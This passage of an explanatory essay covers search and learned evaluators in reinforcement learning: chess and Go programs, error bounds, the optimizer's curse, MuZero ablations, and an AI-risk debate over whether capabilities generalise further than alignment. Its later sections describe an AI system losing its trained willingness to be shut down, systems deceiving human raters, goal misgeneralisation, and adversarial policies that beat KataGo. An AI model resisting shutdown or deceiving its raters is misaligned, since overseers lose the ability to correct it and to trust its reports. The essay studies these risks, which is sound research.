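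So both networks that play without search learned their judgement from programs that did search. That search still costs money when the training data is generated, and *Search-contempt* (2025) estimates that generating AlphaZero's training games cost millions of dollars.

The language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general-purpose system, did much worse. It had a rating of 1755 on Lichess's scale for games against other programs, while the specialised network had 2299. The language model could also write letters and answer questions about history, which a chess rating doesn't measure. It is an old model, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

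### Equal strength, unequal transfer

Even within chess, players who are equal on one measure can differ on another. The 270-million-parameter network solved 95.4% of the puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, but AlphaZero's rating over whole games was 171 points higher. The network's rating was about 600 points lower against programs than against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

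When opponents play on in lost positions, the network can fail to play coherently. The training data gave every position with a forced win a score of 100%, whether the win was three moves away or ten. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced mate in three but chose a move that led to mate in five. The slower win would do no harm if the network stuck to it, but the network has no record of its plans, so it may start on a different win on the next move. Each extra move is another chance to blunder, and the network sometimes drew games it had been certain to win. A discount like the courier's would help, because a win in three would score 0.81 and a win in five 0.66. Enough search to see the mate would also help. Ruoss and colleagues instead had Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's five best moves all scored above 99%.

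Stored judgement can also be right where deep search is wrong. In a game against Stockfish, Leela was losing but built a *fortress*, an arrangement of pieces that the stronger side cannot break into. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and scored the position at +7, where +3 means a win is over 99% likely. Its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, but the game was a draw. Monroe and Chalmers gave the position to their network, which put the chance of a draw at 76% without any search and picked the only move that held. Searching deeper did not help Stockfish, because the position in a fortress barely changes and its evaluator scored the later positions as wins too.

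AlphaZero with 400 simulations and Leela looking one move ahead are nearly equal at ordinary chess. Suppose a tournament abolishes castling. AlphaZero could apply the new rule throughout its search as soon as someone changed the rules it simulates with. Leela would apply it to only one move, and its scores for the resulting positions would still be based on games in which both sides could castle. Judging by the courier example, AlphaZero should cope better, although its evaluator would also be out of date and the advantage might be small. Ruoss and colleagues tested only ordinary chess, so their ratings don't show whether this is true.

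AlphaZero used the same search procedure for chess, shogi and Go, with the same settings apart from one adjustment for the typical number of legal moves. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting each time from random play, so the shogi evaluator contains nothing learned from chess.

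## What deeper search does to an evaluator's errors

In the courier example, deeper search prevented two of the narrow agent's mistakes and caused a third. Looking further ahead gives the evaluator's score less weight in the total, so its errors matter less. It also gives the agent more end states to choose from, and an agent that picks the state with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high.

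### Why lookahead shrinks an error

Suppose the evaluator is never wrong by more than ε (epsilon) in any state, and the world model is perfect. After k simulated steps the evaluator's score has a weight of γ^k, so the total for any action is wrong by at most γ^k·ε. The worst case is an agent that underrates the best action by that much and overrates a worse one by the same amount, which costs it up to 2γ^k·ε. It could make such a mistake at every step for ever. Adding up these losses, with later ones discounted, multiplies them by 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). The agent's total reward therefore falls short of the best possible by at most

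2γ^k·ε / (1 − γ)

Sikchi and colleagues state this limit for k = 1. To extend it to larger k, we can use a result from *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018). An agent looking k steps ahead makes the same choices as one looking a single step ahead with a better evaluator, whose scores come from a (k − 1)-step search. Each step of that search multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

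With γ = 0.99, the weight γ^k is 0.90 at ten steps, 0.61 at 50 and 0.37 at 100. For an evaluator that is never wrong by more than 1, the limit on the loss is 181 at ten steps, 121 at 50 and 73 at 100. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, totals lie between 0 and 100, so no agent can lose more than 100 and the first two limits guarantee nothing. Getting the limit down to 1 would take about 530 steps. With γ = 0.9, the limit falls from 18 at one step to 7 at ten.

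Real losses are often much smaller than these limits. Bertsekas (2024) explains why in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* by treating lookahead as a step of Newton's method, which solves an equation by following its tangent line. Here, the equation is the one that defines the true values. When Newton's method starts close to the solution, the remaining error is roughly proportional to the square of the starting error, so a small error almost disappears. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that only one of the k steps is a Newton step. The others each shrink the error by a factor of γ, which gives the Newton step a better starting point.

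Bertsekas illustrates this with a simple control problem. The numbers here are invented. A drone hovers one metre from its target, and its distance from the target doubles every second unless it corrects. Each second adds a penalty equal to the square of its distance plus the square of its correction. The lowest possible total penalty is 4.236. Suppose the evaluator is useless and assigns every end position a penalty of zero.

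- With one step of lookahead the drone sees no reason to correct, and it drifts away.
- With two steps it corrects by a metre each second, which keeps it one metre off for ever.
- With three steps it halves its distance every second, at a total cost of 4.333.
- With four steps the total cost is 4.238.

The last two results show the effect of the Newton step. The three-step agent behaves as if it looked one step ahead with an evaluator that estimated the cost at 3, and the four-step agent as if the evaluator estimated it at 4. The evaluator's error is about five times smaller in the second case, and the excess cost is almost 50 times smaller. This problem has no discounting, so the γ^k limit would not have guaranteed any improvement.

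Bertsekas notes that if there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1, a long enough lookahead makes the agent's choices optimal however bad its evaluator is. Looking further ahead shrinks the effect of the evaluator's error until it is smaller than the gap between the best action and the next best. He also thinks long lookahead contributed more to AlphaZero's success than its trained evaluator did. But Ruoss and colleagues' tournament suggests the evaluator can matter about as much, since Leela looking one move ahead came close to AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

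### Adding errors in the world model

A learned world model makes mistakes of its own, and they accumulate with depth. Suppose that at each step the model assigns at most a share ε_m of the probability to the wrong next states. After t steps, up to t·ε_m of the probability may be in the wrong place. With R_max for the largest reward and V_max for the largest score the evaluator can give, Sikchi and colleagues limit the resulting error in a plan's score to

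C = R_max·ε_m·(0 + γ + 2γ² + … + (k − 1)·γ^(k−1)) + γ^k·k·ε_m·V_max

The sum covers the simulated rewards, and the last term the evaluator's score for an end state that the agent may not reach. A plan's score can then be wrong by up to C + γ^k·ε. The table gives this total for γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, scores up to 100, and a model that misplaces a thousandth of the probability at each step.

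| Lookahead depth | Evaluator wrong by up to 5 | Evaluator wrong by up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 19.0 |
| 50 | 6.9 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 13.6 |

Deeper search increases the worst-case error with the better evaluator and reduces it with the worse one. The threshold is 9.9, the largest error a score could have if the agent simulated forever with this model and never used the evaluator. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that lookahead helps when the evaluator's errors outweigh the model's, which they think is likely when an agent has little data.

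### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose an agent compares ten equally good options, and its evaluator adds a normally distributed random error to each score, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is unbiased on its own, but the agent picks the highest of the ten, which is too high by 1.5 on average. With 100 options the average overestimate is 2.5, and with 1,000 it is 3.2. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*.

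The curse does no harm when the options are equally good, but it does a lot when the evaluator is less reliable about the bad options than about the good ones. Suppose one familiar option is worth 1 and the evaluator scores it exactly, while the others are unfamiliar, worth 0, and scored with the random error above. With one unfamiliar option, the agent chooses wrongly 16% of the time. With ten it does so 82% of the time, and with 100 almost always. The agent chooses worse when it compares more options, even though its evaluator has not changed.

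Deeper search compares more plans, which makes the winner more overrated, but it also shrinks the errors by a factor of γ at each step. With ten actions per step, there are ten one-step plans but 1,000 three-step plans. If the agent compares every plan and the errors in its end scores are independent, then with γ = 0.9 the winner is overrated by 1.4 at one step, 2.0 at two and 2.4 at three. This overrating peaks at about 2.6 around the fifth step and then slowly falls. With γ = 0.99 it keeps growing until about the fiftieth step, which is far too deep for an agent to search every plan.

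This doesn't contradict the limit on the agent's loss, because ε is the largest error in any state, including states the agent has never visited. A search over many plans selects for the evaluator's largest errors, whereas a shallow search mostly encounters ordinary ones. An evaluator that is accurate on average can therefore still guide search poorly.

### Search that made a good learner worse

Chang and colleagues found this problem in robot control by comparing two programs that learn from trial and error in simulated bodies. TD-MPC2 searches three steps ahead before each action. MR.Q has a similar design and learns a similar world model, but uses it only to improve its internal description of the situation and acts directly from its learned policy. Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's search procedure to MR.Q and ran TD-MPC2 without it.

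The procedure considers 512 three-step plans at a time, 24 of them from the learned policy and the rest random. It scores each plan with the k-step formula, keeps the 64 highest-scoring, and samples new random plans near them. After six rounds, it takes the first action of one of the highest-scoring plans. Because every round selects for high scores, when the evaluator overrates a plan, later rounds sample more plans near it.

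Search lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of 17 tasks. It raised TD-MPC2's score on 11 of the 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies, but lowered it on four of the five from Gym, another standard set. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, search raised TD-MPC2's score by 234 and lowered MR.Q's by 757, out of a possible 1,000. MR.Q's world model predicted the next state more accurately than TD-MPC2's on most of the tasks, so a worse world model could not explain the difference.

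Chang and colleagues traced it to a mismatch in training. When search chooses the actions, the program's experience comes from search, but its evaluator still learns to score what the learned policy would do next, because running a search for every training example would take too much computation. The evaluator must therefore score actions that rarely or never occur in its data, and it tends to overrate them. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) had already reported a form of this problem in TD-MPC2, where search led the evaluator to overestimate the learned policy.

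One test compared the evaluator's scores with the rewards the programs went on to collect. Adding search to MR.Q produced large overestimates on nearly every task. The overestimate was smallest on the one task where search helped, a four-legged "ant". TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, and its largest overestimates were on the five tasks where it did better without search.

They fixed this by training ten evaluators instead of two and using the lowest of the ten scores, both in training and at the end of each simulated plan. An unfamiliar action then scores highly only if all ten evaluators overrate it. They called the new program MRS.Q and ran it ten times on each task. The Gym scores in this table are relative to those of an older algorithm, and the others are fractions of 1,000.

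| Program | Gym | Control Suite | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Search without the repair lowered MR.Q's average score on three of the four benchmarks and raised it on the fourth, where the humanoid also has to control its hands. The repair reversed most of the drop on the first two benchmarks, but MRS.Q scores about the same there as MR.Q without search, and slightly lower on the Control Suite. MRS.Q's clear gains were on the humanoid tasks.

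MRS.Q combines several changes, so Chang and colleagues also altered them one at a time. Going back to two evaluators lowered performance by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the humanoid with hands, but by only 0.04 on the Control Suite. Twenty evaluators did about as well as ten. Keeping the lowest score in training but using the average score during search lowered performance by 0.33 on Gym, so the search itself needs a cautious evaluator. When they had TD-MPC2 use the lowest score from ten evaluators, its average performance rose slightly on all four benchmarks, though the gain on Gym was within the margin of error.

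Three rival programs address the same mismatch by training the policy to imitate what search chooses. MRS.Q beat all three on every benchmark except the Control Suite. Chang and colleagues think imitation is difficult because the actions search chooses change much more during training than the learned policy's actions do.

Using ten evaluators for caution adds much less training time than search does. On one Gym task, MR.Q trained in 10 hours, MR.Q with ten evaluators in 16, and MRS.Q, which uses search, in 53. All the searches looked three steps ahead, so the experiments compare search with no search but don't test greater depths.

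Sikchi and colleagues use a related form of caution when a robot learns from a fixed set of recordings. Their method simulates each plan in several learned models and subtracts a multiple of the models' disagreement from the plan's score. It also keeps the search close to the learned policy, which limits how many unfamiliar plans it can try.

### Learning from what search finds

An evaluator could avoid the mismatch by learning from the search, but the obvious way of doing this can make its errors larger. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) studies an agent that follows a k-step search for m steps, adds up the rewards, and uses its old evaluator to score the state it reaches. The total becomes the new score for the starting state. The paper proves that one such update can multiply the evaluator's largest error by as much as γ^m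 + γ^k, where γ is the discount factor, and gives a four-state example that reaches this limit. With γ = 0.99, m = 1 and k = 10, the limit is 1.89, so the largest error could nearly double.

To choose an action, a k-step search calculates a value for each state the agent could reach in one step, and these values are more accurate than the evaluator's own. If the agent learns from them and its starting scores meet a condition that is easy to arrange, each round of learning multiplies the evaluator's largest error by at most γ^k, where γ is the discount factor.

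Too little lookahead can also harm training. Winnicki and Lubars (2021), in *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse evaluators that only approximate the true values. They find that learning may never converge unless the agent combines enough lookahead with enough simulation of its current policy.

The score of a deep plan also assumes that the agent will carry the plan out. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a tightrope walker. A confident walker steps onto the rope and crosses it, while a hesitant one never steps on. Many learning programs change their behaviour gradually, by mixing a little of the new policy into the old. But a walker who follows the confident policy only half the time will sometimes step onto the rope and then hesitate.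 If the penalty for falling is larger than the reward for crossing, this is worse than staying on the ground. With one-step lookahead, any mixture of the old policy and the improved one is guaranteed to be at least as good as the old, but with deeper lookahead, only a complete switch is.

### Go programs that more search did not save

Taking the lowest of ten scores works when the evaluators make different mistakes. It would do little about a mistake they all share, and an opponent can look for such mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find them in KataGo, an open-source Go program that combines a neural network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker learned from games against it. The attacker eventually won more than 97% of games at settings where KataGo played better than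 any human, even though amateurs can beat the attacker.

The attacker mainly lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then surrounds it. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until shortly before the attacker captures it. More search helped KataGo only slowly, and at 10 million simulations per move the attacker still won roughly 70% of games.

Search probably fails to correct the error because the error is systematic. The network overrates the ring in nearly every position where it appears, so the search can score millions of positions and get the same wrong answer from almost all of them. A simulation corrects the mistake only if it continues to the point where the ring's capture is obvious. Stockfish had the same problem with Leela's fortress, where it scored billions of positions as wins.

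*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for KataGo: training it on hand-made examples of the attack, training it over many rounds against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of these protected it against the attacks already known, but none held up against attackers trained specifically to beat the defended programs. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

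### When more depth corrects and when it exploits

Search corrects an evaluator when the simulated steps contain something the evaluator has missed, such as a reward, a collapsed road or the capture of a ring. Within a single task, this happens more often from some states than from others, which is why Rosenberg and colleagues vary search depth by state. The world model also has to be accurate enough that its errors don't outweigh the ones the search removes.

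Search exploits an evaluator's errors when the extra steps lead to states unlike those the evaluator learned from and the errors vary a lot between those states. The number of options matters more than the depth. With γ = 0.9 and the random errors used earlier, an agent that chooses between ten one-step plans overrates its choice by about 1.4. With ten ten-step plans from a good proposal policy, it overrates its choice by about 0.5. A deep search among a few sensible plans can therefore be safer than a shallow search among thousands of strange ones, provided the proposal policy includes a good plan.

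Overestimates cause most of the harm. Efroni and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's scores are exactly what some policy would earn, then looking ahead from them with a perfect model, to any depth, never does worse than that policy. The policy might be poor, and the scores far below the best possible, but the agent will not chase rewards that do not exist. Taking the lowest of several scores helps for the same reason, even though this makes the evaluator less accurate on average if its errors were balanced to begin with.

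Designers can check which of the two effects is stronger by comparing the score of each plan the agent chooses with the reward it then collects, as Chang and colleagues did. If the scores are consistently too high, and the gap grows as the agent compares more plans, the search is finding the evaluator's mistakes. The check works only in situations the agent actually meets, so KataGo would have passed it in ordinary games.

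## Does skill at searching carry over to new situations better than judgement does?

KataGo's tree search worked as well in the games it lost to the attacker as in any others. KataGo lost those games because its network scored rings of stones wrongly. Some AI safety researchers expect the same pattern in much more capable systems. They claim that when training produces both a way of searching and a way of scoring, the search will work in more new situations than the scoring. Such a system would still plan well in an unfamiliar situation, but toward an outcome nobody had chosen.

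### Two ways for judgement to fail

A cook who trained in Lyon takes a job in Osaka. He plans each dinner by working back from the moment the guests sit down, which works as well in Osaka as it did in Lyon. His palate is less reliable in Osaka. He learned on stocks made from bones, so halfway through a sauce made with seaweed stock, he can't tell whether it will turn out well. He also likes richer sauces than his new guests do, so he can serve exactly the dish he intended and still disappoint them.

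The cook makes an error of *estimation* when he misjudges the half-made sauce, since he is wrong about how close he is to a sauce that is good by his own standards. The rich sauce is an error of *aim*, because his scores are accurate for a goal that the guests do not share. The evaluator V in the k-step formula mixes the two, as one number reflects both how good an outcome would be and how likely the agent is to reach it. Only errors of estimation make the cook worse at getting what he wants. With a bad aim, he may still become very good at making sauces that are too rich.

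People discussing AI risk often shorten the claim to "capabilities generalize further than alignment", where alignment means having the aims that the developers intended. This could mean that a system's accurate beliefs and useful skills hold up in more environments than its honesty does. More often it is a prediction that developers will reward a system on many kinds of task, hoping for general skill and good aims, and get general skill with some other aim. Both readings are mainly concerned with a system's aims, whereas most experiments on search measure estimation.

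### The case for search

Predicting accurately and planning well help with almost any difficult task, whatever the goal, so nearly every kind of training encourages both. A cook who misjudges an oven burns the fish, and will set the oven differently tomorrow. Aims get no such automatic correction. If the guests politely finish a sauce they dislike, the cook has no reason to change his taste. An AI system's aims are shaped mostly by people's ratings of its behaviour, and people can only mark down problems they notice. Developers also have far more data about how the world works than about what people want.

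A search procedure also need not be tied to one goal. *General-purpose search* is any process that can take a wide range of problems or goals and return a plan that does well on each, as a route planner does for any start and destination. Such a procedure is useful even to a system trained toward a single final goal, because solving one problem usually means solving smaller ones. To serve dinner at eight, a cook must have the fish ready by five to eight, and he can plan both with the same procedure. Some researchers hope to make a trained model safer by finding where its search takes in a goal and putting a different goal there.

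Training may favour a general planning procedure because it is compact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a special routine for one kind of goal takes up 50 units of a network's capacity, while a general procedure takes up 1,000 units plus 10 for each kind of goal. Both approaches take up 1,250 units at 25 kinds of goal, and the general procedure is smaller beyond that. Subgoals count too, so a system might pass 25 quickly. A system that learned the general procedure could also plan for goals that never came up in training.

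An efficient search needs *heuristics*, shortcuts that narrow down where to look. Many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal, so they still work when the goal changes. If the kitchen has one oven, "plan around the oven" is good advice for a wedding or a child's birthday, because the oven limits every menu. A planner can also create its own heuristics by dropping a constraint and solving the easier problem that remains. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is never longer than the real route and which the planner can calculate for any exit.

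These heuristics carry over between goals but not always between environments. Planning around the oven, for example, wastes a cook's attention in a kitchen with six ovens. This part of the argument therefore gives good reason to expect search to carry over to new goals, but less reason to expect it to carry over to new environments.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that at some point an AI system's capabilities will start to generalise far beyond its training, well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its good behaviour will not generalise with them. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He thinks good capabilities form something like an "attractor well", because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so different systems develop the same skills. Those skills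 leave open what the system optimises for, and he sees no comparable pull towards what its developers wanted.

Soares also expects the slide to undo earlier safety training. Suppose a laboratory trains a system to let its operators shut it down, and also trains it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. He predicts that only the second lesson will carry over, because clear thinking helps with almost any aim and being shut down gets in the way of almost any aim.

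Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection gave apes hunger and sexual desire because these led them to leave more descendants. When their human descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. AI developers can foresee the problem and adjust their training, which weakens the analogy. Soares grants that this gives them a better chance than natural selection had, but he sees little hope in current proposals. He describes his post as a summary of his position rather than a full argument for it.

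His prediction is hard to check in advance. He expects systems to keep improving on measures of good behaviour before the turn, so he does not count a language model's skill at moral questions as evidence against him. He admits this is inconvenient. He says a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might systems passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn.

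### The case for judgement

Beren Millidge, who drew the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation, is among those who hold the opposite view, that judging is easier to learn than doing. Most people can tell a good meal from a bad one, but few can cook a good one. Errors in doing can also compound. A cook who gets each step right 99% of the time will get through 100 steps without a mistake in 37% of attempts. If an unfamiliar kitchen lowers that accuracy to 95%, the figure falls to 0.6%. A diner who tastes only the finished meal makes a single judgement, so the same drop in accuracy lowers the diner's chance of being right from 99% to 95%.

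A system may also need little extra learning to acquire the right aim. If it understands people well enough to be very capable, it already has detailed knowledge of what they want, and training only has to make it pursue that. Training the language model GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, but fine-tuning it to summarise text cost only thousands.

Supporters of the original claim reply that a judge has to hold up when something searches for its mistakes. Suppose a diner wrongly approves 5% of bad meals, and a cook keeps serving bad meals until one passes. The chance that at least one of 100 bad meals gets through is 99.4%. Small error rates compound for the diner here, as they did for the cook. This is a form of the optimizer's curse, and the attack on KataGo exploited a similar weakness. Judging may well be easier than doing as long as nothing is searching for the judge's mistakes.

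They also doubt that people's ratings show what people want. A system that deceives its raters gets high marks, and people's stated preferences often conflict with their choices and their later opinions. The other side answers that people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases, and would reliably say they don't want to be killed. It adds that reward in training need not become a system's goal, because reward strengthens some internal habits and weakens others without settling what the system ends up pursuing. Humans learn from rewards all their lives, and most do not pursue reward above everything else.

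A different objection is that training may not produce a separate search procedure. People seldom list options and score them, and doing so takes a lot of computation, so training may favour systems that do as little of it as possible. Such a system's skill and judgement would come from the same learned material and could fail together.

One reply is that "search" covers more than listing options and includes any process that returns good plans for a wide class of problems. That would include Gaussian elimination, which solves sets of linear equations by fixed arithmetic without trying any wrong answers. But search defined this way carries over to new problems almost by definition, so the claim that it carries over better than judgement loses most of its content. To test the claim, researchers need a system whose search they can identify separately from its judgement.

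### Switching MuZero's search on and off

MuZero's tree search is an explicit program, so researchers can switch it off or replace it. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) did both in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified Ms. Pac-Man called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and control of three simulated bodies.

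MuZero uses search to produce examples for its policy to imitate, to choose actions while gathering experience, and to choose actions after training. The researchers built versions that searched deeply for only some of these purposes. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained program and 100 is the score of the full MuZero.

| Where the program searched deeply | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
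| To produce examples for the policy | 68.5 |
| To act during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and to act after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Removing search after training lowered the median score by about ten points, but the drop was much larger on some tasks. In Go, the win rate against a program of strong amateur level fell from 72% to 40%, and the score for swinging a double pendulum upright fell from 620 to 203. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score fell by only 7%.

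Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to one, two, three or five steps while the policy was learning, then tested the policy without search. Two steps were enough for reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees still helped there. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the policy worse. Because the policy was tested without search, these results do not show how far ahead an agent must look when it acts.

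Searching more after training helped little. Raising the number of simulations per move from the usual level to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 points, possibly because errors built up in the learned world model. When the researchers replaced that model with each game's exact simulator, more search raised the median by only about two points.

### A different search, then a different maze

Hamrick and colleagues also kept the trained networks but replaced the tree search with *breadth-first search*, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version did not use the learned policy to guide the search. Performance collapsed with any amount of search. It also collapsed with the exact simulator, so errors in the world model cannot have caused this.

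In Sokoban, the agent has five possible actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once and score the result. When the agent took the action with the highest score, it did far worse than when it followed its policy. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the evaluator makes larger errors on actions the policy would seldom choose. Chang and colleagues later traced the trouble in their robot-control programs to a similar mismatch.

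In the transfer test, agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and then played new ones, some from the same random generator and others with a hand-made layout like that of Ms. Pac-Man. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, and beyond that scores dropped sharply. The exact simulator gave larger gains, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But scores still levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the test mazes directly, and they began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Since the model was perfect and the search procedure worked, the remaining possible causes of this shortfall are the evaluator and the policy.

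This left Hamrick and colleagues unsure why an agent would need a world model to generalise. If the evaluator and policy do not generalise to a new situation, search does not make up for the failure, and if they do generalise, the agent may not need the model for this.

The courier example suggests a partial answer, since after the road collapsed the world model was up to date and the evaluators were not. The maze experiment did not create this gap, because the layout of a new maze is visible, so the policy and the evaluator can respond to it as directly as the search can. Hamrick and colleagues also caution that they studied agents with a single task each, in mostly predictable and mostly visible worlds. Their results are from 2020 and all come from one family of programs.

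### Larger puzzles and stranger ones

The agent that restacked 488 blocks after training on fewer than 30 did so without search. Aichmüller and colleagues also tested whether adding search would have helped. In training, their system solves puzzles with weighted A*, a standard search method that always continues from the option with the highest value of

f = g + w·Q

Here g is minus the number of moves already made, Q is the evaluator's estimate of minus the number of moves still needed, and w is 2, which gives the estimate extra weight. The search results improve Q, and the improved Q guides the next search. After training, the system can use the same search or take the action with the highest Q at every step.

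The test puzzles came from a 2023 planning competition and were much larger than those in training. In the Spanner domain, for example, training puzzles had up to 28 objects and test puzzles up to 833. The last column of the table shows results with the learned evaluator replaced by FF, a classical heuristic that needs no training and scores a state by solving an easier version of the puzzle in which actions never undo anything.

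| Domain | Learned scores, no search | Learned scores with search | FF heuristic with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% | 12% |
| Childsnack | 41% | 29% | 0% |
| Ferry | 87% | 77% | 67% |
| Floortile | 20% | 28% | 8% |
| Miconic | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Rovers | 24% | 11% | 31% |
| Satellite | 61% | 33% | 67% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% | 34% |
| Spanner | 100% | 27% | 33% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% | 34% |

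Searching lowered the share of puzzles solved in eight of the ten domains, partly because of the puzzles' size. The hardest Childsnack puzzle has more than 46 million possible actions at the start, but each search could expand at most 10,000 options and run for at most an hour.

The other reason is that, as Aichmüller and colleagues found, the evaluator's ranking of the actions available from a single state held up much better on larger puzzles than its comparison of distant states did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system is ten moves into a good route with 100 still to go, and the evaluator estimates 40. Another state, two moves from the start, needs 120 more, and the evaluator estimates 30. Since f counts the estimate double, it is −10 − 80 = −90 for the good route and −2 − 60 = −62 for the other, so the search abandons the good route. An agent that doesn't search only ranks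 the actions available from its current state, so only the order of those estimates matters.

Search did much better on smaller unfamiliar puzzles. On 1,000 new Sokoban puzzles with the same board size and number of boxes as in training, the system solved 681 without search and all 1,000 with it. In *PushWorld*, a related game with tools and oddly shaped objects, the system trained on computer-generated puzzles and was then tested on 63 harder ones designed by hand. It solved 5 without search and 48 with it, so its judgement alone usually failed on these puzzles, but search made up for much of the shortfall.

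LAMA, a classical planner that learns nothing, solved 60 of the same 63 puzzles. It calculates its heuristics from each puzzle's description, so the puzzles don't need to resemble any training data. It also examined about 30 times as many states as the learned system. In the competition domains, with the same search procedure and budget, search using the FF heuristic solved more puzzles than search using the learned scores in five domains and fewer in the other five. Some judgement therefore carries over as widely as the search procedure, provided the agent can calculate it from an exact description of the problem.

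How a system searches during training also affects how well its judgement carries over to new situations. Aichmüller and colleagues trained the same kind of network with AlphaZero's tree search instead of weighted A*, then tested it without search. It solved no test puzzles in six of the ten domains. They add that larger search budgets or a better implementation might have changed this result.

The judgement that works best on the training puzzles may not carry over best to new ones. In Spanner, an agent can pick up every spanner it passes, which wastes moves but works on puzzles of any size. Aichmüller and colleagues suspect that aiming for the shortest solutions eliminates this habit, which made training on Spanner unstable.

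### Agents that kept their skill and lost the goal

In all of these tests, people defined the goal, and the puzzles measured how well the agent could estimate how to reach it. The best-known experiments on aim were published by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in 2022. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran to the right-hand end, often passing the coin on the way. In a maze game where the reward had always been in the top right corner, the agent kept heading for that corner after the reward was moved.

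The agents' skill carried over further than the goal their trainers intended. This supports the point about feedback, because every training level penalised falling into a pit and none penalised ignoring the coin.

The coin experiment is weaker evidence about search, because its agents did not search explicitly. They reacted to what was on the screen using learned policies, so the skill that carried over had been learned in training rather than computed by search at run time. It is also unclear whether any aim failed to carry over. "Go to the coin" and "go to the right" led to the same behaviour in every training level, and the agent seems to have learned something closer to the second, which it then pursued in new levels. Hubinger and colleagues' example of an agent that might be seeking doors or red things is ambiguous in the same way.

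### Which part of search fails

Search in a hybrid agent relies on a *procedure* (the rule for what to simulate next and how to combine the results), proposals and an evaluator. These three parts do not carry over to new situations equally well.

The search procedure carried over to every new maze and puzzle, but this proves little because people wrote the procedure and it ran unchanged. When it fell short, it was usually because the search required too much computation, as with the 46 million actions in Childsnack. None of the experiments tests a search procedure that a network has learned, which is the kind that Soares and the compactness argument refer to.

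The policy's proposals helped mainly by keeping the search away from the evaluator's mistakes. Tree search, which used proposals, and breadth-first search, which did not, had the same evaluator, but only breadth-first search's performance collapsed. Hamrick and colleagues think this is also why too much search did less damage in the maze test, where the policy kept the tree search closer to familiar states. The policy can do this only while its proposals are sensible, and they may not be in a new enough situation.

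The clearest failures were in the evaluator's estimates. They were wrong for actions that the policy rarely takes, and in large puzzles the evaluator could not compare distant states, although it still ranked neighbouring options well. The search procedure itself therefore carries over further than judgement does, but an agent needs both to plan. If its estimates fail in a new situation, its planning fails too, and it becomes incompetent rather than skilful with the wrong goal.

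That incompetence may not last if an agent keeps learning in the new situation, which Hamrick, Aichmüller and their colleagues did not let their agents do. Such an agent has a strong reason to correct its estimates, because bad ones make it fail by its own standards. Its aim may not improve in the same way. The cook in Osaka will soon know when a seaweed sauce is ready, but he will keep making it too rich until a guest complains. Improving an agent's aim likewise depends on someone still checking the results against what they wanted and being able to tell when the results fall short.

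## Step-by-step reasoning in language models as search

MuZero's proposal policy, world model, evaluator and search procedure are separate, so Hamrick and colleagues could switch one off and measure the effect. A language model that reasons before it answers produces a single stream of text. We can call that text a search only if we identify which parts of it are proposals, predictions and evaluations.

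Suppose a traveller gives a language model a railway timetable and asks how to get from Bern to Gdańsk in a day. The *state* is the text so far, including the question, the timetable and any reasoning the model has written. A *step* is the next stretch of reasoning, perhaps a paragraph that tries the first morning train. The *proposal policy* is the probability the model gives to each possible continuation. The model samples from these probabilities, so asking twice can produce two different paragraphs.

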